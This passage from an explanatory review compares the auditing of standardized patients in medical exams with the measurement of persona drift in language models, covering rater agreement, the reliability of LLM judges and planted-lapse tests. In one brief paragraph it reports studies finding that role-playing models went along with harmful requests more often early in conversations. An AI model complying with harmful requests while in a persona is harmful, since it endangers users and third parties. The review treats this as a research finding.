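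The researchers then cut each conversation off at ten evenly spaced points, from beginning to end, and added test questions at each point. An LLM judge rated the characters' replies within the conversations from 1 to 5 for knowledge, style and staying in character. One of the researchers checked 250 of the judge's ratings across all the tests and agreed with them fairly well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.65).

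All three ratings fell over the conversation, and they fell further when the user wanted ordinary help than when the user asked about the character. The ratings fell less for larger models, but they fell somewhat even for the largest. Even the longest conversations were well under each model's maximum context length, so the models had not run out of room.

On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers also moved away from the character's traits and toward the answers the same model gave with no role. The researchers then used a program to find wording that distinguished replies in character from replies with no role, such as "Magnificent" for the boastful Gaston and "As an AI" for the model with no role. By the last round, the program found 41% fewer of these patterns than at the start.

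The hairdresser's candidates ask almost entirely about her, which is the kind of conversation in which the characters held up better, and an eight-minute encounter is much shorter than 100 rounds. But if she drifts toward the default assistant, she will probably start to offer facts that she should give only if asked. An audit should therefore check late turns especially closely for facts she gives before being asked. These results come from famous characters, whom a model already knows from its training, so an invented patient might drift more or less.

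Moving back toward the default isn't always a fault. At the start of the conversations, the models playing a role were more likely to go along with harmful requests than the same models without one. They refused more of these requests as the conversations went on, so a tester who measured only safety would have recorded an improvement.

### Long coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, studied a model's default character instead of an assigned role. They collected records of 57 long sessions, mostly programming, in which people used the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex. The session they used to compare models had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 separate assistant steps, such as opening a file or running a test.

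To test a model at a given point in the session, the researchers gave it a copy of the conversation up to that point and asked an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was. They then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect later measurements. An auditor can't do this with a human SP, because an unexpected question at eleven o'clock may still be on her mind at noon.

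They also needed a comparison, because any long text might affect a model's answers. They gave the model meaningless filler of the same length, divided into the same number of turns, and asked the same question. The human equivalent is an SP who spent the morning in the station without meeting anyone. An LLM judge then scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the trained assistant), without being shown which text had come before it. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session.

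Ding and colleagues measured this gap in 23 models from ten organizations, nearly all of them at 12 points in the session. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 models. Among the models tested at all 12 points, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. In one example, after filler the model said it had no preferences, but after the real session it chose Python. On purely factual questions, nearly all the models showed almost no gap.

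Across all 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checks, and it shrank slightly afterwards. The researchers usually gave the model only a fixed amount of text from each session, which could have hidden a gradual build-up, but whole sessions produced the same pattern. Passages in shuffled order and passages from unrelated sessions had similar effects. Almost any real work seems to change how models answer these questions. The change looks more like a systematic error that sets in near the start than like a performer tiring over the day.

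The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on the judge. When the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 on the whole collection, their main judge found an average gap of 0.165, but judges from five model families disagreed on whether the average was above or below zero. The rankings are safer to use than the individual figures because the judges agreed more on which models drifted more. All five rated Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 as drifting more than Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

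It is also debatable whether naming a favorite language is a fault, because that depends on the persona specification. One developer might want an assistant to deny having preferences, while another might be happy for it to recommend Python. Ding and colleagues judged all 23 models by one standard. The comparison with filler shows that the answers changed, but judging whether they got worse would require each developer's specification.

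Measured drift seems to depend on both the topic of the conversation and the method of measurement. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which tracks drift in models' internal activity, reports it most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy and finds coding conversations generally stable. Ding and colleagues found a change after coding sessions, but they tested for it by asking personal questions. A model may keep its usual manner while coding and still answer such questions differently afterwards.

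### The distance between two answers

A tester can avoid using a judge by calculating how far an answer has moved from an earlier one. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, do this for models that play people seeking advice. Before the conversation starts, they ask the model probe questions about its character's concerns, emotions and motivation. They ask the same questions again at later turns. If *A*(0) is the answer to a probe before the conversation and *A*(*t*) is the answer at turn *t*, then:

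drift at turn *t* = 1 − cos(*E*(*A*(0)), *E*(*A*(*t*)))

*E* is an embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. Identical answers have a cosine of 1 and therefore a drift of 0, while answers with nothing in common have a cosine near 0 and a drift near 1.

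A crude embedding that counts words makes the calculation easy to follow. Suppose the probe asks the hairdresser about the steroid cream. Each answer in the table has seven different words, so its cosine with the first answer is the number of words the two share, divided by seven.

| Answer | Words shared with the first answer | Cosine | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My friend's steroid cream has not helped" (before the conversation) | 7 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
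| "The steroid cream I borrowed did nothing" | 2 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| "My friend's steroid cream has really helped" | 6 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The hairdresser who rewords a correct answer gets a drift score five times as high as the one who reverses the fact and says the cream really helped. A doctor who heard the reversed answer might prescribe more of the cream, while the rewording would make no difference.

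Real embeddings do much better than this because they place "did nothing" close to "has not helped". But they still reduce the whole answer to one list of numbers, and a single "not" may barely change it, especially in a long answer. A patient who describes her rash for five sentences and gets one fact wrong could have a lower drift score than one who tells the same story accurately in a different style.

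Like line-to-line consistency, the formula compares the model only with itself, so it misses a wrong answer that never changes. The score also has no direction. If the wording varies at random between answers, every later answer will differ somewhat from the first, so the average drift will be above zero even though the portrayal isn't shifting in any particular direction.

A tester can correct for random variation by asking the probe several times before the conversation and measuring how far those answers are from one another. Later answers suggest drift only if they are clearly farther from the first answers than those are from one another. For facts, checking each answer against the blueprint works better. The distance is more useful for quickly picking out conversations for someone to read.

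Luo and Laban used their formula to compare two ways of showing a model the conversation so far, and the better one reduced average drift by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and the type of question. Most of these differences were statistically significant, but a reader cannot tell from the figures alone whether the character changed her mind about something important or just phrased her answer differently.

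### The other speaker's influence

Any audit in which one model interviews another also measures the interviewer's influence. Ko and Geiping studied that influence by having pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. Each model argued with a copy of itself in some debates and with a different model in others. They turned every reply into an embedding and compared where the debates ended.

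When models debated themselves, each tended to end up in its own region of the embedding space, whatever the topic. Some debates were repeated from three different random starting points and ended similarly. When two different models debated, their last replies were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. Some pairs hardly moved, and one pair ended up 68% closer.

To find out which model had moved, Ko and Geiping calculated a pull. Let *a* be the point where a model ends when it debates itself, *b* the point where its opponent ends when debating itself, and *m* the point where the model ends when the two debate each other. Then:

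pull = (*m* − *a*) · (*b* − *a*) ÷ |*b* − *a*|²

A pull of 0 means the model has not moved toward its opponent's usual ending, and a pull of 1 means it has moved all the way there. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27. Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and other models began to do the same when they debated it.

The models also moved sideways, neither toward nor away from the opponent, by roughly three quarters or more of the distance between the two usual endings, and the pull doesn't measure this movement. Moving toward an opponent's style is also different from giving up a role. Grok 4.1, for example, kept to a strong position throughout, while GPT models that had to oppose a proposal sometimes became more supportive of it.

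The hairdresser should become less embarrassed when a candidate is kind, as her blueprint requires, but she should not start talking like a doctor because the candidate does. An auditor can tell required changes from drift by running the same patient with a kind, a brusque and a highly technical candidate, and checking whether each change in her behavior follows a rule in the blueprint.

The software that runs the test can also cause changes that look like drift. When Luo and Laban fed two copies of GPT-4o-mini the conversation in the usual way, human annotators found that 82% of sampled conversations had at least one message that fitted the partner's role better than the speaker's, as when an advice-seeker gives advice. The annotators found no such messages after the researchers relabeled each earlier message as the model's own or its partner's. The models and roles were the same, so much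 of the apparent failure came from how the test presented the conversation. Anyone auditing a simulated patient should check these labels before attributing drift to the model.

### Three time scales

A model's portrayal can change during a conversation, between separate conversations, or between versions of the model. The table lists the closest human equivalent for each.

| Time scale | Nearest human case | Main difference |
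|---|---|---|
| Within a conversation | An SP's exam day | The earlier text stays in front of the model; the SP has only her memory of earlier encounters |
| Across fresh conversations | The same SP meeting one candidate after another | The model keeps nothing from the conversation before |
| Across model versions | A new performer taking over the role | The change may happen without the prompt writer's knowledge |

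**Within a conversation.** A long conversation with a model is more like an SP's whole exam day than a single encounter, because eight minutes gives an SP little time to drift. Over a day, what she has already done can affect what she does next, as it can for a model over a long conversation. The causes are probably different. An SP gets tired, while a model's role instructions make up less and less of the text it receives as the conversation grows. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that this dilution explains why models return to their default behavior.

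To audit the hairdresser on this scale, a tester could write 40 candidate messages in advance and run the conversation several times with the messages in different orders. The tester would copy the conversation at the start and after 10, 20 and 40 messages, and ask the same probe questions in each copy, perhaps one about gloves and another about how she feels about her hands. A broad question such as "Is there anything else?" would show whether she had become too forthcoming. As in Ding and colleagues' study, a filler conversation of the same length would show how much of any change came from length alone. Raters would then score the answers against the blueprint in random order.

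Changes that the blueprint requires should not count as drift. Baig and colleagues report that the SPs in the ectopic pregnancy case were supposed to look lethargic by the end of the encounter, but most failed to make this change.

Unless the system stores memories between conversations, a model's tenth conversation of the day should be no different, on average, from its first. An SP, by contrast, still remembers after lunch the rude candidate at eleven and the answer she fumbled at noon. A fixed version of a model also doesn't forget its training from one week to the next, whereas Manitoba's performers perhaps forgot some of their training in portraying emotions.

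Coding assistants have something closer to a rest break. When a session gets too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, so the model keeps the gist and loses the details. Ding and colleagues measured drift before and after 169 of these summaries and found that the gap changed by only 0.03 points on average. Testers should not treat a summary as a fresh start, because it did not reliably bring the model back to its usual character.

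Fresh conversations can still differ considerably, because models usually choose their words partly at random and the other speaker may steer them differently. Luo and Laban ran ten conversations with each of 500 characters for every pairing of models. They measured the cosine distance between everything a character said in one conversation and everything the same character said in another. The character's consistency depended heavily on which model asked the questions. When GPT-4o-mini played both sides, the average distance was 0.09. When it played the same kind of character but talked to DeepSeek-V3.2, the distance rose to 0.34. Conversations with different characters were about 0.50 apart in both settings.

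An audit on this scale should use the same candidate messages every time and check each feature of the case separately, as Tamblyn did. It also needs enough conversations. If the hairdresser gets the gloves wrong in one conversation out of 20, a tester needs 59 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. The tester should spread them over several days and record the time of each. Models don't tire, so if errors become more common from Monday to Friday, the provider may have changed the model or its settings, or the system may be storing something between conversations.

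**Across model versions.** A new model version needs fresh approval, as a new performer would, because it may be more or less steady than the old one. Ding and colleagues extended their study to newer models in September 2026 and found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6. In their earlier tests, Claude Opus 4.8 had drifted less than GPT-5.5. If the results are comparable, Claude Opus became less steady between versions and GPT became steadier.

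A tester can prepare for a change of version by keeping a fixed set of candidate messages, probe questions and saved answers. Ideally, the tester should run the old and new versions through the whole set in the same week, before the provider withdraws the old one. Raters should then score both sets of answers together, in random order and without version names. Comparing the new scores with scores from six months earlier would have the same problem as comparing exam scores, because the rater might have changed as well. This is a particular risk with an LLM judge, since its provider may have replaced it too.

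## Checking the people and models that do the rating

If the hairdresser's score drops, either she or her rater may have changed. Researchers usually check raters by having two people score the same encounter, or one person score it twice. But ratings can agree and still be wrong, so one group of researchers sent trained examinees into a real exam, knowing in advance what score each should get.

### Percent agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

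The simplest way to compare two raters is to count how often they give the same rating:

percent agreement = 100 × items rated the same ÷ all items

Percent agreement between raters is high whenever nearly every item gets the same rating. Two raters who each passed a random 99% of replies, without reading them, would agree about 98% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let *p*(o) be the proportion of items on which the raters agree, and *p*(e) the proportion on which they would agree by chance if each gave out ratings at random but at their usual rates. Then:

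kappa = (*p*(o) − *p*(e)) ÷ (1 − *p*(e))

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance is negative. A related measure, Fleiss' kappa, works for three or more raters.

Suppose two raters read 1,000 of the hairdresser's replies. Each flags seven as out of role, but they never flag the same one. They disagree on 14 replies and agree on 986, so their agreement is 98.6%. By chance, they would both pass a reply with probability 0.993 × 0.993 and both flag it with probability 0.007 × 0.007, which add up to 0.986098. So:

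kappa = (0.986 − 0.986098) ÷ (1 − 0.986098) ≈ −0.007

To two decimal places, that is −0.01. The table compares this case with two others.

| Replies each rater flags, of 1,000 | Flags in common | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 98.6% | −0.01 |
| 7 | 5 | 99.6% | 0.71 |
| 500 | 493 | 98.6% | 0.97 |

The raters in the first row agree that the hairdresser rarely leaves her role, but they never agree on when she does. Percent agreement reflects the first fact, and kappa reflects the second. When flags are rare and both raters use them equally often, kappa is roughly the share of one rater's flags that the other rater also gives. In the second row, that share is five out of seven, or 0.71.

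Kappa can also be low because one rater is stricter. If one rater flags seven replies and the other flags the same seven plus seven more, kappa is only 0.66, the highest value possible at those rates. Tamblyn therefore also calculated kappa as a fraction of the highest value the raters could have reached.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It splits the variance of the scores, a measure of how spread out they are, into three parts: real differences between performances, differences in how strict the raters are, and whatever is left over. In the form that suits most rating studies:

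ICC = V(performances) ÷ (V(performances) + V(raters) + V(remainder))

Suppose one rater gives three performances 60, 70 and 80, and another gives them 50, 60 and 70. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, because they rise by the same amounts. The ICC is only 100 ÷ (100 + 50 + 0), or 0.67, because it treats the second rater's strictness as disagreement. If the pass mark is 65, the middle performance passes with the first rater and fails with the second.

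The ICC also depends on how much the performances differ. If the first rater's scores were 78, 80 and 82 and the second's were still ten points lower, the ICC would fall to 0.07, even though the raters would disagree by as much as before. Well-trained SPs tend to perform alike, so a low ICC for their portrayals does not necessarily mean that the raters are poor.

Averaging several raters' scores reduces the effect of any one rater, so the ICC of an average is higher than that of a single rater. When the three experts in the study by Yang and colleagues scored medical students' interviews, the ICC was 0.80 to 0.85 for their average, depending on the skill, and 0.58 to 0.66 for one expert. The lower figures are the relevant ones for anyone who plans to use a single rater.

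### Rare lapses in an AI patient

The same three experts checked whether each of the AI patient's 2,350 messages kept to the script. At least 99.8% passed, yet Fleiss' kappa was about zero, for the same mathematical reason as with the hairdresser's two raters. A failure rate of 0.2% is fewer than five messages, so kappa depends almost entirely on whether the experts flagged the same ones.

The experts agreed closely on what each student message was trying to do, such as asking about past illnesses or offering sympathy, with a kappa of 0.84, so carelessness does not explain their near-zero kappa for script adherence. Yang and colleagues attribute the near-zero kappa to the lopsided ratings, which is fair if the question is whether the patient often leaves its script. But it also means that a developer could not rely on the flags to find which messages to fix. For disclosure, where 99.3% of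 messages passed, kappa was 0.31. When one expert thought the patient had revealed something too early, another expert probably agreed only about a third of the time.

Because the researchers settled labels by majority vote, this kind of disagreement can also make a patient look better than any one expert thinks it is. If three experts each flag seven messages in a thousand, with no overlap, 21 messages are flagged, but the majority vote passes all 1,000. An audit of rare lapses should therefore also report how many messages at least one expert flagged, and the experts should go back over those messages together.

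### How Tamblyn qualified raters

Tamblyn used three graduate students in social work to score the accuracy of SPs' portrayals. A research associate went over the meaning of every checklist item and practiced on two or three recordings with them. Each rater then scored the first ten encounters of a case and rescored them within a week. If the two sets of ratings agreed on fewer than 90% of items, the rater received more training and repeated the test.

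By the end, the repeat ratings agreed on 90% to 100% of items, depending on the case. Most of the remaining disagreements were about whether the performer had volunteered a fact or given it in reply to a question. Agreement on whether the fact was correct was 96% to 100%.

Those figures are a little less impressive than they look, because performers got most facts right. In the severe allergic reaction case, 67 of 70 repeat ratings (96%) matched. But performers presented about 97% of that case's features correctly, so a rater who marked a random 97% of the features as correct would have matched about 95% of the time.

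A repeat test also cannot detect a mistake that the rater makes both times. The sore throat patient is supposed to say she is not eating. A rater who accepts "I'm eating less" as correct will probably accept it again a week later, and the test will count this as agreement.

In the 1987 exam, one rater scored all the encounters in a case, which kept differences between raters from looking like differences between performers of that case. But it made the cases harder to compare. The sore throat performers had some of the lowest scores, possibly in part because their rater read the checklist strictly. A second rater on even a few of the recordings would have helped settle this.

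### Standardized patients as raters

In many exams the SP also scores the candidate by filling in a checklist from memory after the candidate leaves. In a third study, Tamblyn tested how reliably SPs do this. Fifteen SPs from Southern Illinois and 29 from Manitoba watched recordings of the case they had played three or four months earlier and completed the exam's original forms. The study used 456 recordings and 252 checklist items. SPs from both universities watched the same recordings, so differences between their scores could not come from the candidates.

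Overall, ratings agreed 81% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.45. Agreement varied widely by item, and was slight or poor on 36% of items and excellent or perfect on 40%. For a student's total score on a case, the ICC between two SPs was only about 0.41. Differences between raters accounted for 22% of the variation in scores.

Some of the disagreement was systematic. SPs from Southern Illinois gave scores 7% lower on average than SPs from Manitoba did, and they tended to fail more students. If the two universities had used a common pass mark, a student's result could have depended on where the exam took place.

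On single items, SPs agreed better with their own earlier ratings (kappa 0.52) than with other SPs' (0.40), as one would expect. But on total scores, they agreed slightly less with their own earlier ratings (ICC 0.37) than with other SPs'. This is probably because they made the earlier ratings during the exam, just after playing the patient, and the later ones while watching a screen. The comparison therefore reflects a change in the task as well as any change in the rater.

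Only the type of behavior being rated made a significant difference to agreement. Tamblyn had expected badly designed forms to cause disagreement, but the number of items, ambiguous wording and the amount of judgment required had no significant effect. Communication was particularly hard to rate consistently. Exact agreement on a seven-point scale rarely rose above 40%, so Tamblyn merged the scale into three levels.

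The SPs who rated most consistently also tended to play their patients most accurately. Both tasks require thorough knowledge of the case and attention to detail, so a program might use a short rating test to help choose performers.

### Rater drift

A rater who starts the day at the agreed standard may be stricter or more lenient by the end. Coetzee and Monteiro (2019), in *DRIFT happens, sometimes*, looked for such rater drift in five administrations of the same high-stakes, 12-station OSCE. They found that scores became progressively harsher in only one of 228 examiner scoring opportunities. The candidates whom that examiner saw early gained a small advantage, which changed the result of one person, who was close to the pass mark on all the other stations.

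That is reassuring for this exam, but Coetzee and Monteiro note that earlier work found broader effects, and they suggest that examiner training may have kept drift rare. The single case in 228 opportunities to check could also be due to chance. Because the study used only scores, it could not rule out that a performer who changed during the day caused it.

Having the rater score old recordings again, mixed in with new ones, would settle this. The same check works for LLM judges, whose ratings can change when a tester rewords their instructions or a developer replaces the model. Testers should also give the judge each transcript in a fresh conversation, because its ratings of earlier transcripts may influence later ones.

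### Examinees with a known score

A standardized examinee is a person trained to perform as a student at a known level and sent through an exam to test the scoring. Pangaro, Worth-Dickstein and colleagues (1997), in *Performance of 'standardized examinees' in a standardized-patient examination of clinical skills*, tried this in a prototype exam for fourth-year medical students, with twelve 15-minute encounters. They trained seven medical residents to pose as students. In six of the twelve cases, the "strong" examinees were to perform 80% of the checklist items and the "weak" ones 40%, and each knew exactly which items to perform.

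None of the SPs noticed anything. Across 40 encounters, their records differed from what the examinees had been trained to do on 84 of 659 checklist items, or about one in eight. Either side could have caused a discrepancy, since the examinee might have forgotten to ask a question or the SP might have forgotten that he asked it.

To find out which, the researchers watched the recordings of cases in which fewer than 85% of items matched. They estimated that the examinees had followed their training on 97% of items and that the SPs had scored 91% correctly. After the corrections, the strong examinees averaged 77.3% and the weak ones 44.0%, close to their targets, and the strong examinees outscored the weak ones in every case. The researchers found 47 discrepancies, most of them in communication skills, which were also hard to rate in Tamblyn's study.

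The method is more informative than comparing two raters, because it provides a right answer that does not depend on either rater. But that answer is slightly uncertain. Suppose an examinee was supposed to ask about gloves but forgot, and the SP recorded that he had asked. The record would match the training plan, so nobody would check the tape unless the case had many other discrepancies. The 91% may therefore be a little too high.

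Standardized examinees can also show whether something irrelevant affects the scores. Worth-Dickstein, Pangaro and colleagues trained eight people to reach the same failing score on six cases (*Use of "standardized examinees" to screen for standardized-patient scoring bias*, 2005). Four acted confident and four acted insecure. Seven lay reviewers could clearly tell the two groups apart, but the SPs' checklist scores did not differ between them.

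With four people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate bias. Checklists may also be fairly resistant to bias, since they mostly record whether something happened. A confident manner might have more influence on a rating of overall impression, or on the rating of a candidate who nearly passes.

### How closely LLM judges match people

Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by having people rate a sample of the same material. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reported an overall kappa of 0.65 between their judge and one of the researchers, but the separate results ranged from 0.12 to 0.96.

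In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a user asks a model to do a task in a professional role, such as cardiologist or data scientist. In a larger check, three people scored 100 pairs of responses with the judge's checklists, without knowing which response in each pair came from a model with a role. The table combines results from both studies.

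| What the judge assessed | Study | Kappa between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply refuses a request | Luz de Araujo and colleagues | 0.96 |
| Whether a reply reflects the assigned role's perspective | Ji and colleagues | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| Whether the model sticks to earlier commitments about the task | Ji and colleagues | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| Which of two answers to a question about the role is better | Luz de Araujo and colleagues | 0.44 |
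| Whether the tone suits the task and audience | Ji and colleagues | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Whether the style stays the same from turn to turn | Ji and colleagues | 0.06 to 0.51 |
| Which of two answers to a general question is better | Luz de Araujo and colleagues | 0.12 |

Judges do well when the rubric describes something a reader can point to, such as a refusal. But the high kappa for refusals also depends on the sample. The judge and the researcher agreed on 98% of replies, slightly less often than the hairdresser's two raters, whose kappa was −0.01. About half the sampled replies must have been refusals, so the judge and the researcher were less likely to agree by chance, which made their kappa higher.

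The 0.12 may be due more to the question than to the judge. The judge had to choose the better of two answers even when both were right or both were wrong, and in those cases its choice was close to random. A rubric that allowed ties would have been a fairer test.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues give no kappa for the ratings most relevant to drift, which measure how well each reply kept to the character. On a five-point scale, the judge and the researcher gave the same score 64% of the time and came within one point of each other 94% of the time. But two raters who used only fours and fives would always be within one point of each other. Comparing agreement on early replies with agreement on late ones would also help support a claim about drift. If the judge is stricter than people only toward the end of a conversation, a steady character will seem to drift.

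In the study by Ji and colleagues, the judge's overall kappa with the three people was 0.60 to 0.70, and the people's kappa with one another was 0.62, so by that standard the judge is about as good as another person. But agreement on whether the style stayed the same was weak even among the people, and the researchers decided not to base any numerical claims on those ratings. This is the most important result in the table for portrayal consistency, and it suggests that "consistent style" needs a clearer definition before either people or models can score it.

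### Judges that repeat their mistakes

Some testers run an LLM judge several times and take stable scores as a sign that it is reliable. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested this assumption with two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the human raters' average. Their scores were also too high, by about 23 and 10 points. The human raters agreed with one another almost perfectly, so disagreement among them can't explain the result.

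The judges were small models, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards. Leading models would probably match people better. But any judge, whether a model or a person, can repeat a score without getting it right, and both of these judges would have passed Tamblyn's test of repeat ratings.

### Near misses

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, built a benchmark that tests judges against known answers. They started with replies written to show a particular personality trait, such as high agreeableness. In the easy version, the judge decided whether a reply fit that trait or its opposite. In the hard version, they created near misses by swapping in a profile or a reply that belonged to a different trait. The reply still made sense in the conversation but was no longer meant to fit the persona.

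On the easy version, GPT-5.4 gave the right match the higher score 97% of the time. On the hard version, a judge succeeds only if it scores the right match above two near misses. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 45% to 47% of groups, depending on the prompt. Selene Mini, the judge that Luz de Araujo and colleagues used, succeeded in 24%.

The 24% is below the one-third success rate of ranking the three at random because ties count as failures, and a judge with a five-point scale produces many ties. On a measure that gives half credit for a tie, where guessing scores 50%, Selene Mini scored 66% and GPT-5.4 scored 79%. Both can detect near misses to some extent, but not dependably.

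In PRISM, the researchers' own method, a model answers three narrower questions about each reply: what the reply is for, how it treats the other person and how it is worded. For each question, the model chooses between a description that fits the persona, one that is unclear and one that conflicts with it. PRISM averages the probabilities the model gives to the fitting descriptions. PRISM succeeded in 68% of the hard groups with a fairly small Qwen model.

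Much of PRISM's lead over GPT-5.4 probably comes from ties, since PRISM's scores are averages of probabilities and are rarely equal. When ties get half credit, the lead shrinks from more than 20 points to about two. Splitting up the question still seems to help, because PRISM got 81% on that measure, while the same Qwen model got 72% when asked for a single overall score. Single overall scores also shifted when the researchers changed a five-point scale to a seven-point one, so testers should not change the scale halfway through an audit.

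Some of the near misses may not be real mistakes. A reply written to show high extraversion could be warm as well as talkative, and a judge could reasonably accept it as agreeable. This ambiguity is harder to avoid with personality traits than with facts. If the blueprint says the hairdresser's steroid cream hasn't helped, a reply that says it has is wrong.

### When judges share a blind spot

Using several judges and checking whether they agree can make up for one judge's unreliability if their mistakes are independent. Three judges who each independently miss 20% of lapses will all miss the same lapse less than 1% of the time. But if all three miss the same 20%, perhaps because those replies are fluent and polite, the extra judges catch nothing more. The three could agree on every reply, with a kappa of 1, and still miss a fifth of the lapses.

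Language models are likely to share blind spots because their developers train them on much of the same text, and sometimes on one another's output. SPs at one university may also share habits because the same trainer taught them. In Tamblyn's study, the gap between Southern Illinois and Manitoba became visible only because raters from both places scored the same recordings.

Ji and colleagues made a similar comparison, using judge models from four developers to score the same 200 pairs of responses with the same checklists. All four judges rated the work as more complete when the model was given a professional role, but their ratings differed on whether the role helped the model stick to its earlier commitments about the task. On a five-point scale, the role raised the commitment scores from Qwen and Gemini by 0.11 and 0.12 points and lowered those from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.45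 and 0.40.

A researcher who had used only Qwen and Gemini, or only GPT and Claude, would have seen two judges from different companies agree almost exactly, but the two pairs gave opposite results. Disagreement between judges shows that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, and finding out which pair is right requires something other than another judge.

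### Planting lapses in transcripts

Transcripts with planted lapses can test a judge the way standardized examinees tested SPs. The tester starts with conversations in which the hairdresser follows her blueprint, has two people check them, and then changes one reply in a copy of each. The table gives some possible changes.

| Lapse | Faithful version | Planted version |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed fact | Her friend's steroid cream has not helped | Her friend's steroid cream is working |
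| Early disclosure | She mentions childhood eczema when asked about earlier skin trouble | She mentions it when asked what brings her in |
| Withheld fact | Asked how she protects her hands, she says she wears no gloves | She says she just gets on with it |
| Invented fact | She takes no new medicines | She has started taking allergy tablets |
| Wrong emotion | An unkind remark makes her more embarrassed | She laughs it off |
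| Wrong voice | Her hands are red and cracked | She has "erythema with fissuring" |

With 50 conversations for each type, the tester has 300 lapses and 300 unchanged originals. The judge receives them in random order, one at a time, and marks any reply that departs from the blueprint. Two figures describe the result:

hit rate = planted lapses flagged ÷ all planted lapses

false alarm rate = faithful replies flagged ÷ all faithful replies

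The tester should report the hit rate separately for each type of lapse, since a judge might catch every reversed fact and hardly any early disclosures. The tester can also write two versions of the same lapse, one polished and one clumsy, as in the study of confident and insecure examinees. If the judge catches the clumsy version more often, its scores partly reflect fluency.

Both rates are needed to interpret an audit. Suppose a judge has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and it reads 10,000 replies of which 100 contain lapses. It will flag 90 of the lapses and 495 of the faithful replies, so the patient appears to slip in 5.85% of replies when the true figure is 1%. The tester can correct for this:

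true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. But when lapses are rare, a small error in the estimated false alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the tester had wrongly estimated that rate at 4%, the result would be 2.2%, more than double the true lapse rate. Having a person read all 585 flagged replies is safer, and still much less work than reading 10,000.

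The same test works for human raters if the tester mixes the planted transcripts with real ones. A person who knows that half the transcripts contain a lapse will search harder than usual. People will also need fewer transcripts per session and should not see both versions of a conversation close together, because they may remember the first.

The results have a margin of error. If a judge catches 45 of 50 early disclosures, its true hit rate could plausibly be from about 79% to 96%. Some "faithful" conversations may also contain mistakes that both checkers missed. When the judge flags one of these conversations, somebody should reread it before counting the flag as a false alarm, as Pangaro and colleagues did when they went back to the recordings.

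A more serious problem is that planted lapses may be easier to find than natural ones. An edited reply can clash with the sentences around it, and a judge may notice the clash without noticing the error. If a language model writes the lapses, it may leave out the kinds that language models tend to overlook. Changing one reply also cannot reproduce the drift of a patient who becomes slightly more forthcoming over forty turns. To test for that drift, someone would have to make small changes throughout the conversation and have people confirm that the overall change is noticeable.

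The method also needs a clear standard for what counts as a lapse. If testers change a reply to show a lapse in the assistant's "good judgment" but people disagree about whether the new reply is worse, there is no known answer to test the judge against.

Testers can make the set more realistic by adding lapses that people find in real conversations, including those the judge missed. They should keep the set private so that it does not end up in a future judge's training data, and retest the judge on it whenever they change the judge's model, instructions or rating scale.

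## Correcting a portrayal that has slipped

When a rater finds a fault in a portrayal, SP trainers use a feedback loop to correct it. They watch the performer, live or on a recording, and tell her exactly where she departed from the role. Then they watch her again, and if the fault persists, they retrain her or take her off the case. Researchers have started to build similar loops for language models, and one large experiment compares several of them.

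### How SP programs correct performers

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A qualitative exploration of quality assurance for standardized patient in China*, interviewed 23 educators, examiners and SPs from 12 institutions, who described both immediate and slower corrections. At one university, staff watch exams through a one-way mirror and send a reminder to any SP whose performance is unsatisfactory. A regional simulation center records every encounter, and when a problem comes up, its educators review the recordings and talk to the SP and the examiners. The center also runs an annual refresher on whatever its SPs did badly the year before. SPs who consistently fail to please the examiners get more training or leave the pool.

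Correcting a portrayal during an exam means that candidates don't all face the same test. Suppose staff notice at eleven o'clock that the hairdresser has been volunteering her childhood eczema, and tell her to stop. Earlier candidates were told a fact that later ones have to ask about, as the case intends. Staff should at least write down when they stepped in, so that the exam's organizers can compare scores from before and after.

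Telling a performer about a fault may not be enough to correct it. Educators at one hospital found that briefing their standardized patients on the need for consistency didn't work, so they added rehearsals in which they ask each performer many questions in rapid succession. Such rehearsals probably help most with random errors.

Many exams have had no feedback loop for SPs' portrayals. Baig and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody regularly assessed the portrayals and that people generally assumed the training had worked. They suggested that examiners give SPs and their trainers feedback after each exam to help the next group of candidates.

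### A 90% standard for cancer patients

*The social and behavioral influences (SBI) study* sets out a much tighter schedule. Actors visit doctors unannounced, all playing the same man with lung cancer and severe bone pain. Some actors are Black and others white, and some play the patient as asking a lot of questions while others play him as more passive. The researchers want to know whether race and assertiveness affect how doctors treat the pain, so any other difference between the actors could be mistaken for a difference in the doctors.

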